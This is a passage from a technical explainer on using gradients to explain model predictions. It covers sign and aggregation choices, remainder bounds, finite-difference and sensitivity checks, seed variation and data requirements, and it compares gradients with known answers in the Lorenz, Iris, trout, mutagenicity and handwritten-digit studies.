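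Normalising the inputs also changes what gradient times input measures, because zero now stands for the training average and the average becomes the baseline. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues multiply the absolute gradient by the absolute standardised value, so a patient with exactly average blood glucose gets a score of zero for glucose, however large the gradient is.

### Signed, absolute or squared entries

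The signed entries contain all the information in the gradient. Taking absolute values or squares discards the direction of each effect, so one can no longer tell whether a higher income would help or hurt. Squares also exaggerate differences. If age has a standardised effect of 0.15 and the other feature has one of 0.04, age accounts for 79% of the total in absolute values and 93% in squares. Both measures rank single features in the same order.

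The ranking of groups of inputs can depend on how their partial derivatives are combined. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016) explains a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic and receives each word as a list of 300 numbers. Each word's score is the sum of its 300 squared partial derivatives. The scores of all words add up to the squared length of the gradient, though Arras and colleagues note that this total is not directly related to the amount of evidence for the topic. Summing absolute values instead can change the ranking. For example, a word with partial derivatives 0.3 and 0.3 ranks above a word with 0.5 and 0 by the sum of absolute values (0.6 to 0.5), but below it by the sum of squares (0.18 to 0.25).

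Arras and colleagues also show how losing the sign can make an explanation less useful. They compare squared gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output value backward through the layers and gives each input a signed share. In a post about space, LRP marked the word "ride" as strong evidence against topics other than motorcycles, whereas the squared gradient could only mark it as mildly important. They then took posts that the network had misclassified and deleted words in order, starting with those that scored lowest for the correct topic. With LRP, this improved accuracy because the lowest-scoring words were evidence against the correct topic. The words with the lowest squared gradients hardly affected the prediction, and deleting them helped less than deleting words at random. Part of this gap arises because gradients measure slopes rather than contributions,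 so the missing sign doesn't fully explain it.

For images, dropping the sign makes more sense. The sign of a pixel's entry shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the prediction, which matters little to someone who wants to know where in the picture the network is sensitive. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* found that gradient methods consistently depended on absolute values, and used them in its further experiments. In a table with a handful of features, the sign is often the most useful part of the explanation. Sorting the features by absolute value and printing the signed numbers gives a ranking that keeps it.

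## Checking that the local reading holds, and why few inputs help

The gradient describes an infinitesimal change, while a real change, such as adding cement to a concrete mix, has a finite size. The slope predicts the effect of a real change only if the model's output follows a nearly straight line over a change of that size. Baehrens and colleagues assume that class probabilities are differentiable over the whole input space, which guarantees that every input has a slope, but the slope may still be different a short distance away.

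Learning about concrete itself, rather than a model of it, also requires training data that determine the slope. A model has slopes everywhere, even where there were no training data. In their triangle example, Baehrens and colleagues found that explanation vectors near the edges of the plot pointed away from the triangle, although a case there would have to move towards it to join the triangle's class. These vectors were also very short, which is a useful warning sign. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would remove it.

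A partial derivative describes a realistic change only if its feature can change while the others stay fixed, which is often impossible when features are correlated. The reader must also understand the features. Samek and colleagues point out that everyone knows what cement, water and age are, while "superplasticizer" may mean something only to a specialist. Checking these two conditions requires knowledge of the subject and the audience. Smoothness is easier to test, by running the model again, and so is the influence of the data, by retraining the model.

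### How far a slope reaches

Suppose that, along a step $\Delta$ from the input $x$, the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$\lVert \nabla f(y) - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le L\,\lVert y - x \rVert$$

The error of the first-order Taylor approximation then has a simple upper limit, the remainder bound:

$$\Big| f(x+\Delta) - f(x) - \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Delta_i \Big| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

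The true change in the output is the integral of the slope along the step. At a fraction $t$ of the step, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most $Lt\lVert\Delta\rVert$. The average of $t$ between 0 and 1 is one half, so the average difference is at most $\frac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert$, and multiplying by the length of the step gives the bound.

For the rectangle with area $ab$, the gradient is $(b, a)$, which changes by exactly the length of the step, so $L = 1$. If both sides grow by 2, the squared length of the step is 8 and the bound is 4, which equals the actual error found earlier.

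The function $f = \sin(3a) + 0.5b$ is a harder case. At $a = 0.4$ its slope in $a$ is $3\cos(1.2)$, about 1.09. The slope can change by at most 9 per unit of $a$, so the error of the linear estimate is at most 4.5 times the square of the step in $a$.

| Step in $a$ | Change predicted by the gradient | True change | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.054 | +0.044 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| −0.05 | −0.054 | −0.065 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
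| +0.3 | +0.326 | −0.069 | 0.395 | 0.405 |
| −0.3 | −0.326 | −0.637 | 0.310 | 0.405 |

For a step of 0.05, the prediction is usable but about a quarter too high. For a step of 0.3, it has the wrong sign, because the output peaks when $a$ has grown by about 0.12 and then falls. The gradient at 0.4 is exact in both cases, so the errors come from assuming that the slope stays constant over the step.

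The bound can be turned into a limit on the size of the step. Let $g$ be the slope in the feature one intends to change, and suppose one accepts an error of at most a share $\tau$ of the predicted change. The error is at most $\frac{L}{2}s^2$ for a step of size $s$, and the predicted change is $|g|s$, so the step should satisfy

$$s \le \frac{2\tau|g|}{L}$$

In the sine example, the largest step guaranteed to keep the error within 10% is 0.024. Setting $\tau = 1$ guarantees only the sign of the change and raises the limit to 0.24. The sign actually reverses at 0.247, so the limit is only slightly too low here. The limit depends on the slope as well as the curvature, so where the function curves, the gradient is reliable only for very small steps in a feature with a small slope. A small partial derivative is therefore weak evidence that a feature hardly matters.

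The same function is linear in $b$, so the slope of 0.5 holds for a step of any size. Applying $L = 9$ to a step in $b$ would be far too pessimistic, so a separate $L$ for each feature works better. Steps that change several features at once, like those for the rectangle, need an $L$ that also covers the interactions between those features.

Networks built from units of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$ have no finite $L$ because their gradient jumps. The small network in the previous section had a slope of 7 for $x_2$ at the input (2, 0.5). That slope holds exactly until $x_2$ has risen by 0.5, where the second hidden unit switches off and the slope drops to 3. Raising $x_2$ by 1 therefore adds 5 to the output, not 7. One can find the jumps by hand in a network with two hidden units. For larger networks, and for smooth models with unknown $L$, the practical way to check the slope is to run the model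 at other inputs.

### Running the model again at realistic steps

The simplest check is to raise and lower each feature by a realistic amount and compare the changes in the output with the gradient's predictions. With $d$ features this takes $2d + 1$ runs, or 5 runs for two features and 41 for twenty. If raising and lowering a feature both move the output in the same direction, the output has a peak or a trough nearby, which no single slope can describe. In the sine example, raising $a$ by 0.3 lowers the output a little, and lowering $a$ by 0.3 lowers it a lot.

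The same runs give an estimate of the curvature:

$$\frac{f(x+h) + f(x-h) - 2f(x)}{h^2}$$

For the sine function with $h = 0.05$ this is −8.4. Using 8.4 in place of $L$ gives 0.26 as the largest step with a reliable sign, while the true value is 0.247. The estimate is slightly too large because the function curves more strongly a little further on, so it can serve as a rough guide but not as a guarantee.

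Scholbeck and colleagues go further in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* and recommend replacing derivatives with finite changes, the forward marginal effects described earlier. They argue that one needs a step size in mind to interpret a derivative, though not to compute it. People usually read a slope as the effect of a one-unit increase, which means following the tangent for one unit. In their example, following the tangent from 0.5 to 1.5 gives an error almost as large as the true change in the prediction.

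This argument is convincing if the reader has a particular change in mind, such as an extra 1,000 euros of income, because the finite change is then the exact answer for the model and there is little reason to approximate it. If not, somebody has to choose the step, and the result depends on the choice. The options Scholbeck and colleagues list include one unit, one standard deviation and a percentage of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data). For a general check of the model, a fraction of the feature's spread is reasonable.

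A finite step can also end outside the region that the training data cover. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a single feature that ranged from −5 to 5, with an outcome equal to the feature's square plus noise, and computed the effect of adding 1 to the feature. For cases above 4, the step ended outside the training range and the effects became irregular. From 4.5 to 5.5, the true curve rises by 10, but the forest's prediction would rise by only about 5, because it stays flat at roughly 25 beyond the last training case. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest changing the step until it ends inside the covered region, though they admit that how to decide which points lie outside is debatable. An infinitesimal step from a training case never leaves the data, which is a small advantage of the derivative. But a reader who extends the slope by a whole unit leaves the data just as the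 finite step does, and nothing in the calculation shows it.

Comparing the outputs before and after a finite change also doesn't show how the function behaves in between, so the gradient's prediction can match a single step by accident. Lowering $a$ by 1.286 in the sine example changes the output by −1.40, exactly as the gradient predicts, although the output passes through a trough on the way and is rising again by the end. Plotting the output as one feature varies over its observed range, with the others held at the values of the case, makes such a trough visible. Statisticians call this plot an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The forward marginal effect is the vertical distance between two points on the curve, and the partial derivative is its slope at the case.

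When several features change at once and a plot is impractical, one can summarise the shape in one number. Scholbeck and colleagues propose a non-linearity measure that works like the $R^2$ of a regression. It compares the function along the step with the straight line between the two ends:

$$\text{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int (\text{function} - \text{straight line})^2}{\int (\text{function} - \text{its mean})^2}$$

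A value of 1 means that the function is straight along the step. The sine example scores 0.98 for a step of 0.05. For a step of 0.3 it scores about −3, so the straight line fits much worse than a constant would. The measure can't show whether the *gradient* is right, because it uses the line joining the two ends of the step, whose slope may differ from the curve's slope at the starting point. But if the function is nearly straight along the step, the two slopes will usually be close.

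### Comparing gradients at neighbouring inputs

If two nearly identical loan applicants get very different gradients, neither gradient is a good description of applicants like them. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity to measure this. For an explanation $\Phi$ and a radius $r$, it is the largest change in the explanation within that distance of the input:

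$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert y - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \Phi(y) - \Phi(x) \rVert$$

To estimate max-sensitivity, one draws random inputs within the radius, computes the explanation at each, and keeps the largest difference from the original explanation. An alternative measure divides each difference by the distance between the inputs, which gives something like $L$. Yeh and colleagues point out that this ratio can be infinite for the gradient of a network with $\max(0, \cdot)$ units, because the gradient can jump between inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the explanation's scores are bounded, so it is easier to estimate.

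For the gradient of the sine function at $a = 0.4$, max-sensitivity is 0.43 with a radius of 0.05 and 2.60 with a radius of 0.3. The slope at that point is 1.09, so within the larger radius it can change by more than twice its size. The radius should match the changes the reader has in mind, and the features should be in comparable units.

A low max-sensitivity does not by itself make an explanation good. As Yeh and colleagues note, an explanation that returns the same numbers for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero and is worthless. For an exact gradient, though, a low max-sensitivity limits the error of the linear prediction. The gradient along a step of length $r$ differs from the gradient at the start by at most the max-sensitivity, so the error is at most the max-sensitivity times $r$. This also holds for networks whose gradients jump. In the sine example, the limit is 0.02 for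 a step of 0.05 and 0.78 for a step of 0.3, about twice the actual errors. The guarantee requires the true maximum, but random sampling tends to find a smaller value, especially with many features, where a few hundred random directions can easily miss the worst one.

Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity, which tests predictions directly. One chooses a distribution of steps $I$ and averages the squared error of the explanation's predictions:

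$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

"On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" proves that for steps in one feature, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the gradient as the steps shrink to zero. For larger steps, other explanations have lower infidelity. If the only step of interest is raising $a$ by 0.3 in the sine example, the best slope is the true change divided by the step, which is −0.23, while the gradient is +1.09.

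Their experiments used much larger steps than these. On images of handwritten digits, each step went from the digit to a noisy baseline image. The plain gradient had an infidelity of 4.12 and a max-sensitivity of 0.86. SmoothGrad reduced these to 1.84 and 0.23. An explanation they constructed to minimise infidelity for these steps had an infidelity of 0.51. Smoothing helped less with colour photographs from CIFAR-10, where they multiplied the gradient by the difference between image and baseline. The infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94, but the max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15.

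They also asked 16 people to work out from explanations whether a model relied on a picture of an animal or on its caption. With plain gradients, people were right 47% of the time, no better than guessing. With the explanation that minimised infidelity for the removal of one half of the image, they were right 88% of the time. That explanation had an advantage, because its steps removed the same halves that people had to choose between. Still, the result is a good reason to choose the steps for a check according to the question, since a gradient can be excellent for small changes in brightness but useless for predicting what happens when half of the image disappears.

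### Retraining the model

None of these checks can show whether another model trained on the same data would have the same slopes. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two deep models can predict the same label for every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The theorem only requires the labels to match, so the models' scores can still differ away from the class boundary. If two models give exactly the same probabilities throughout a region, their probability gradients must also be the same there, but close agreement doesn't guarantee similar gradients. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100a)$ to a model changes its output by at most 0.01, which few tests would detect, but can change its slope by as much as 1.

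The usual test is to retrain the model several times with different random seeds, which control the starting weights and the order of the data, and compare the gradients for the same case. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports this comparison for classifiers on two datasets, one that gave relatively stable explanations and one that did not. Gradient-based importance varied between seeds on both, in the same pattern as the networks' attention weights. Averaging the model's weights during training made the gradients more consistent.

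Some of the variation in an explanation may come from the explanation method rather than the model. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) separates the two for models of students in four online courses, using counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to the input that would change the prediction. For 100 students per course, five models trained with different seeds gave considerably different importance scores. Five runs of the explanation method on one model, also with different seeds, gave much more similar scores, and for two of the courses the scores hardly varied. The plain gradient has no random component once the model is fixed, so all of its variation between seeds comes from training.

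Summaries over many cases can be more stable than single explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) acknowledges that heatmaps vary with the seed, but finds that correlations between the importance scores of image regions, computed over many images, remain stable for two common network architectures. So a stable summary is not evidence that the gradient for one patient or applicant is stable.

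How much a disagreement matters depends on what one wants to explain. If a bank used a particular model to turn down an applicant, that model's slopes are the relevant ones, even if a retrained model would have had different slopes. An engineer who wants to know whether more slag strengthens concrete should treat the spread between retrained models as a margin of error, and distrust any slope whose sign changes from seed to seed. This margin is probably too small, because new seeds leave the training data unchanged. Retraining on random resamples of the data also tests how much the slopes depend on that data. Neither test would reveal an error that all the models share, such as one caused by an unrecorded feature.

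### Why few inputs help

With few inputs, the same amount of data determines the slopes much better. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, worked out the fastest rate at which any method can learn an unknown function, or its derivatives, from $n$ noisy examples. For a function with $d$ inputs that is $p$ times differentiable, the error in a derivative of order $m$ shrinks in proportion to

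$$n^{-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p-m}{2p+d}$$

For the first derivative of a twice-differentiable function, $p = 2$ and $m = 1$, so the error shrinks as $n^{-1/(4+d)}$. Halving the error takes $2^{4+d}$ times as much data, which is 64 times as much with 2 inputs and about 16.8 million times as much with 20.

Estimating the function's value is the case $m = 0$, for which $r is twice as large. Halving the error in the predictions then takes 8 times as much data with 2 inputs and 4,096 times as much with 20. Slopes are much harder to learn than values, so a model that predicts accurately on held-out data may still have poor slopes. Test accuracy, which practitioners nearly always have, is therefore weak evidence that a gradient is accurate.

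These figures describe how quickly errors fall as data accumulate, not how large they are initially. They are also worst-case figures, set by the hardest function to estimate at a given smoothness. Functions in real problems often have a simpler hidden structure. If the output depends on only 2 of the 20 inputs, or on two weighted sums of them, the problem is roughly as hard as one with two inputs, provided the method can detect that structure. If both the true relationship and the model are linear, halving the error in the slopes takes only four times as much data, however many inputs there are. Greater smoothness also reduces the data needed. With 20 inputs and a function that is four times differentiable, the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error falls from 16.8 million to about 645.

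The theory also has a condition that can fail badly with many inputs. Stone's *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, an earlier paper with the same rate, assumes that the density of the data is bounded away from zero throughout the region of interest. Where there are no data, or where the data never vary in some direction, more examples of the same kind do not constrain the slope.

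Few inputs also make it easier to cover the possible combinations of values, as Saltelli and Annoni showed with a geometric argument in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). In their field, sensitivity analysis has the broader meaning of finding out how much each uncertain input of a mathematical model contributes to the uncertainty of its output. The most popular method there starts from a central point and moves one input at a time.

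Suppose each input can vary over a range of length 1, so that the possible combinations form a cube. Moving only one input from the centre leads at most to the middle of a face, at a distance of one half, so all the points reachable this way lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. With one input, the ball and the cube are the same line segment, as American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* explains. With two inputs, the ball is a disc that fills 79% of the square, and with ten it fills 0.25% of the cube.

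| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball | Data needed to halve the error in the value | Data needed to halve the error in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 79% | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 | 52% | 11 times | 128 times |
| 5 | 16% | 23 times | 512 times |
| 10 | 0.25% | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 4,096 times | 16.8 million times |

(The data columns are for a twice-differentiable function in the worst case.)

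Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, count derivatives at a single point as a one-at-a-time method, even when an efficient algorithm computes all of them together. They add that the ball overstates the region explored, because the points lie on a cross inside it. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Saltelli gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which someone who changes one input at a time will never find.

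This argument doesn't undermine the gradient as a *local* explanation, which describes one loan applicant rather than all possible applicants. Real data also seldom fill the cube evenly, so much of the unexplored volume may contain no realistic cases. The argument does apply when someone extends a gradient to large changes in many features. With ten inputs, a corner of the cube is 1.58 from the centre, about three times as far as the middle of a face. The remainder bound grows with the square of the distance, so for the same $L$ it is ten times as large at the corner as at the middle of a face.

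Having fewer inputs also lets one check more of the model. With two inputs and ten values of each, 100 runs map the whole function, showing where the slope at a given case stops being a good guide. The same grid for 20 inputs would take $10^{20}$ runs. One can still raise and lower each feature separately in 41 runs, including the unchanged case. Testing every pair of features in all four combinations of raised and lowered takes another 760 runs, which is practical for most models. Even a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels.

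## Cases in which the gradient could be compared with known answers

It is more useful to compare a network's gradient with something outside the model, such as the equations of a physical system or established chemistry, than with the network itself. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient, so comparing it with the network would only test the software. If an exact gradient disagrees with the chemistry, the model has learned the wrong slope. Where Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier through a smooth approximation of it, the approximation may also be at fault.

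The six cases below have between 2 and 256 inputs. Only the study of the Lorenz system is recent. The others are older and use models typical of their time, and the researchers often judged the explanations by eye.

| Inputs | Problem | Model | Known answer | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Triangle in the plane | Gaussian process | A plot of the two classes | 2009 |
| 3 | Forecasting the Lorenz system | Neural network | The system's equations | 2026 |
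| 4 | Iris species | Nearest neighbours, through an imitation | Measurements of the flowers | 2009 |
| 10 | Density of trout nests | Neural network | None for the trout | 2003 |
| 142 | Compounds that cause mutations | Gaussian process | Substructures with known effects | 2009 |
| 256 | Handwritten twos and eights | Support vector machine, through an imitation | What the digits look like | 2009 |

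### Shapes in the plane

In the triangle example described earlier, a plot of the two classes shows which features should matter in each region. Baehrens and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on such data and drew its explanation vectors across the plane. The vectors identified the correct feature or features along each edge and at the corners.

This test compares the gradient with the true pattern in the data, and the two agreed because the model had learned the triangle. A classifier with a linear kernel, which gives the score the same slope everywhere, could not represent a triangle, so its explanation vectors described the model correctly but were wrong about the data. Another kernel, with a badly chosen parameter, learned the triangle but left small bumps in the probability. The vectors changed direction at each bump, though they still pointed broadly towards the triangle.

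Outliers distort a gradient more than a prediction. Suppose one stray training point adds a bell-shaped bump to the probability, 0.05 high and with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prediction changes by at most 0.05, but the slope changes by up to 0.30 per unit. Baehrens and colleagues suggest averaging the gradient over a small box around the case, much as SmoothGrad later did with random noise. The box has to be larger than the region the outlier distorts, but small enough not to blur the shape one wants to explain.

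In another of their datasets, single positive points formed a narrow ridge. The model's probability dipped between neighbouring points, and the vectors followed the dips. The vectors therefore reflected the chance spacing of the training points, which affected the model but has no bearing on the classes.

They also describe a case with two features in which the gradient fails completely. Three clusters lie side by side, and the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two, so only the horizontal coordinate matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the gradient is zero for both features. The matrix of second derivatives can still identify the horizontal coordinate, because the probability curves only in that direction. It can't supply a sign, since moving either left or right leads out of the class. Where the probability is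 completely flat, the second derivatives are also zero.

### A chaotic system with known equations

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published three equations, a heavily simplified model of convection in a fluid, that became the standard example of chaos:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z$$

With the usual constants ($\sigma = 10$, $\rho = 28$, $\beta = 8/3$), the state $(x, y, z)$ circles one lobe of a butterfly-shaped region called the attractor and occasionally crosses to the other. Near a crossing, a tiny difference in $(x, y, z)$ can determine which lobe the state circles next.

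Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead from the present state. The network had three hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units, and the data came from a simulation of 200,000 steps. The network's $R^2$ on held-out data was 0.9999.

Because the equations are known, so are the true slopes. A small displacement $(\delta x, \delta y, \delta z)$ of the starting state evolves according to

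$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-\sigma & \sigma & 0\\ \rho - z & -1 & -x\\ y & x & -\beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\delta x\\ \delta y\\ \delta z\end{pmatrix}$$

which meteorologists call the tangent-linear model. One follows the trajectory for 0.25 time units and tracks what happens to a displacement in each input. The result is a table of nine true slopes, one for each pair of input and output. For a state between the lobes with $x = y = 0$ and $z = 15$, it is:

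| Small increase in | Effect on forecast $x$ | Effect on forecast $y$ | Effect on forecast $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| $y$ | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0 |
| $z$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The absolute effects add up to 7.0 for $x$, 8.5 for $y$ and 0.5 for $z$. Higgs and colleagues added up the network's absolute gradients in the same way and found the same order near the crossing, with $y$ largest, $x$ second and $z$ much smaller. The gradients were weak on the lobes and strongest in the region between them, which also fits the known behaviour of the system.

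They then compared the signed slopes with the true ones at 500 states, and also tested several contribution methods. For those methods they built separate references by putting the true slopes into the methods' own formulas. Gradient times input, for example, was compared with true slope times input. The plain gradient scored highest against the true slopes, and the contribution methods scored highest against the references built for them. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with a matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one, except for a variant of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. Signs distinguished matched from mismatched pairs less clearly, agreeing in 90% to 100% of entries for matched pairs and in 65% to 76% for mismatched ones.

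The signed gradients were almost uncorrelated with the scores from gradient times input and related methods (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). This is the same difference as between $a$ and $b$ in $f = 2a + 5b$, but in a trained network with known physics. Anyone who took the gradients for contributions here would learn almost nothing about the contributions.

Agreement with the true slopes varied across the attractor. Higgs and colleagues measured it at each state as the angle between the network's table of scores and the reference table. They compared this angle with the anisotropy of the true slopes, the ratio between the strongest and the weakest response to a small displacement. The network's explanations agreed well with the physics where one direction dominated, as in the corridor between the lobes, but poorly on the stable lobes. For six of the seven methods, disagreement with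 the matching reference fell as anisotropy rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast errors rose with anisotropy, so the explanations could depart most from the physics where the forecasts were best.

Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. In the corridor, a network with the wrong slopes would soon produce bad forecasts. On the lobes, small displacements hardly grow, so many different sets of slopes lead to almost the same forecast, and training does little to select the right one. An $R^2$ of 0.9999 corresponds to a typical error of about 1% of the output's standard deviation, and the slope can be badly wrong even when the output error is that small, as the ripple $0.01\sin(100a)$ showed earlier.

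The result is convincing as a warning against inferring good slopes from good forecasts. It needs some care as a measure of how bad the slopes are on the lobes, because the angle ignores their size. If the network gets the second slope wrong by 0.5, the disagreement by this measure is 0.001 when the true slopes are (10, 0) but 0.11 when they are (1, 0). Slopes on the lobes are small, so modest absolute errors there have a large effect on the measure. The rank correlation between anisotropy and forecast error was also only 0.23, so the forecasts tend to be better on the lobes, but not at every state.

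The training data may also have contributed to the errors. All the training states lie on the attractor, which is close to a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. A partial derivative with respect to a single variable generally involves moving off that sheet, and the training data contain almost no examples of what happens then.

The study also qualifies the advice to compare gradients at neighbouring inputs. In the corridor, the true slopes change quickly from one state to the next, so an unstable explanation may be physically realistic, as Higgs and colleagues point out. A high max-sensitivity still means the gradient is a poor guide to larger changes, but it is not a sign that the network has learned the system badly.

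### Flowers and trout

The Iris data, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, give the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers from three species. Baehrens and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 100 flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. It misclassified 4 of the remaining 50. They then explained its predictions using the Parzen imitation.

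The explanation vectors for *setosa* and *virginica* both pointed towards *versicolor*, but from opposite sides. A *setosa* flower would need larger petals to be classified as *versicolor*, and a *virginica* flower would need smaller ones. Sepal size mattered less. In Fisher's measurements, petal length averages about 1.5 cm for *setosa*, 4.3 cm for *versicolor* and 5.6 cm for *virginica*, so the signs for petal length match the real differences between the species. Averaging the vectors over all the flowers would have partly cancelled the two effects.

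This comparison is an easy test of whether the imitation's vectors match the facts about the flowers. The imitation learns only from the classifier's labels for the training flowers, 97% of which were correct. Its vectors therefore describe the flowers well, but they show little about how the nearest-neighbour classifier behaves for inputs that fall between those flowers.

Ecologists were using partial derivatives of neural networks at about this time, mostly to rank variables over a whole dataset. In 2003 Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, compared seven ways of finding out what a network had learned about brown trout. The network predicted the density of redds, the nests that trout dig in gravel, from characteristics of the stream. Another paper on the same problem lists ten of these, including the area of suitable gravel,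 the mean depth, and the water's speed at the surface and bottom.

Gevrey and colleagues judged the partial derivatives most useful because they gave the most complete results. A method that varies one input while holding the others at fixed values came second. Two other methods, one based on disturbing the inputs and the other on the network's weights, ranked the variables well but were unstable. The classical stepwise approach, which adds or removes variables one at a time and tracks the error, did worst.

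This comparison has no known answer, since nobody knew how much each variable mattered to the trout. "Most complete" is a judgement about usefulness, which is reasonable to compare but different from accuracy. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, made this objection and repeated the exercise with simulated data, for which they had fixed the importance of every variable in advance. The best-performing method, which uses only the connection weights, had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the others scored between 0.28 and 0.74.

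The winning score is a close relative of the gradient. Take a network with one hidden layer, weights $w_{hi}$ from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$, weights $v_h$ from there to the output, and a response curve $s$ for the hidden units. Then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_h v_h\, s'(a_h)\, w_{hi}, \qquad \text{connection weight score} = \sum_h v_h\, w_{hi}$$

where $a_h$ is the total input to unit $h$. The score omits the slopes $s'(a_h)$, the only part of the gradient that varies from case to case. It may be the better choice for a single ranking over a whole dataset, but it would give every stream the same explanation. The simulation therefore counts against partial derivatives as a global ranking method and says almost nothing about their use for one prediction.

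Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek later tested derivatives on synthetic data for which they knew the size and sign of each contribution, and reported in *Two-way interaction of input variables in the sensitivity analysis* that the results were as expected. They also extended the method to pairs of variables. For the trout, the three most important pairs combined the area of suitable gravel with the steepness of the stream, the speed at the bottom and the speed at the surface, respectively. This extension revealed contributions that the single derivatives had not clearly separated. So even with ten inputs, the single derivatives had left out something that these ecologists cared about.

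### Substructures that cause mutations

Among the older cases, the best-documented comparison with outside knowledge has 142 inputs. Drug developers use the Ames test, a standard laboratory procedure, to detect compounds that cause mutations so they can avoid them. Baehrens and colleagues had Ames results for 6,512 compounds and described each one by how often it contains each of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and computed the explanation vector for each of the other 4,512. Given a random mutagenic compound and a random non-mutagenic one, the classifier ranks the mutagenic one higher about 84% of the time. The results held on ten further random splits.

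Chemists already knew some substructures that make compounds mutagenic (toxicophores) and some that counteract them (detoxicophores). The model's 142 inputs included ten toxicophores and five detoxicophores, but the training data didn't label them as such. Nine of the ten toxicophores had positive gradients across most of the test compounds, and all five detoxicophores had negative gradients. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, seemed mostly irrelevant to the model's predictions. Very few compounds contained it, and too few of those were in the training set for the model to learn its effect.

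In a more demanding test, Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 substructures by their mean gradient to see whether someone without this knowledge could have found the toxicophores. The toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, apart from aromatic nitrosamine at 81. The five detoxicophores were almost at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138, where the highest possible for five substructures is 140. A random ranking would give an expected mean of about 71.

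This check compared the gradients with facts about the world, so passing it required both a good model and informative gradients. But the known answers may not be entirely independent of the data, because the list of toxicophores came from a 2005 study of mutagenicity by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, and public collections of Ames results probably overlap. The comparison also used averages over thousands of compounds, which can have the right sign even if many of the individual gradients are wrong. It didn't test whether the sizes were right.

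The steroids come closer to a test of a local explanation. Epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, is one of the toxicophores, but toxicologists had known since 1983 that it does not make steroids mutagenic. The gradients showed this exception. Almost all non-steroids containing epoxide had positive gradients for it, while almost all steroids containing it had gradients just below zero. The mean gradient over all compounds ranked epoxide among the dangerous substructures, which would have misled a chemist working on steroids.

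The gradients could also be close to zero because the model was confident about most steroids, since the gradient of a probability is small when the probability is near 0 or 1. This effect can't make a positive gradient negative, so the slightly negative values do suggest a real difference in what the model had learned. Comparing gradients of the log-odds would have been a cleaner test.

Baehrens and colleagues also found that a second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, seemed less harmful in steroids than elsewhere. They knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature, so they had no known answer to compare it with, and the proper next step would have been a laboratory test. A chemist would also need to remember that the inputs are counts of substructures, and that a real change to a molecule often adds or removes several at once.

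### Twos and eights

The last experiment used images of 16 by 16 pixels, giving 256 inputs. A support vector machine was trained to distinguish handwritten twos from eights on 47 twos and 53 eights. It classified all the training digits correctly and misclassified 5 of 100 test digits. Baehrens and colleagues again explained it through a Parzen classifier that imitated it, and displayed each explanation vector as an image of the strokes to add or remove.

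For many twos, the vector showed which parts to add to make an eight. For others, it also showed which strokes to remove. One "two" in the training set was really a dash included by mistake. Its vector was just as orderly, showing what to add and remove to make an eight, so a reader could not have told from it that the example was faulty.

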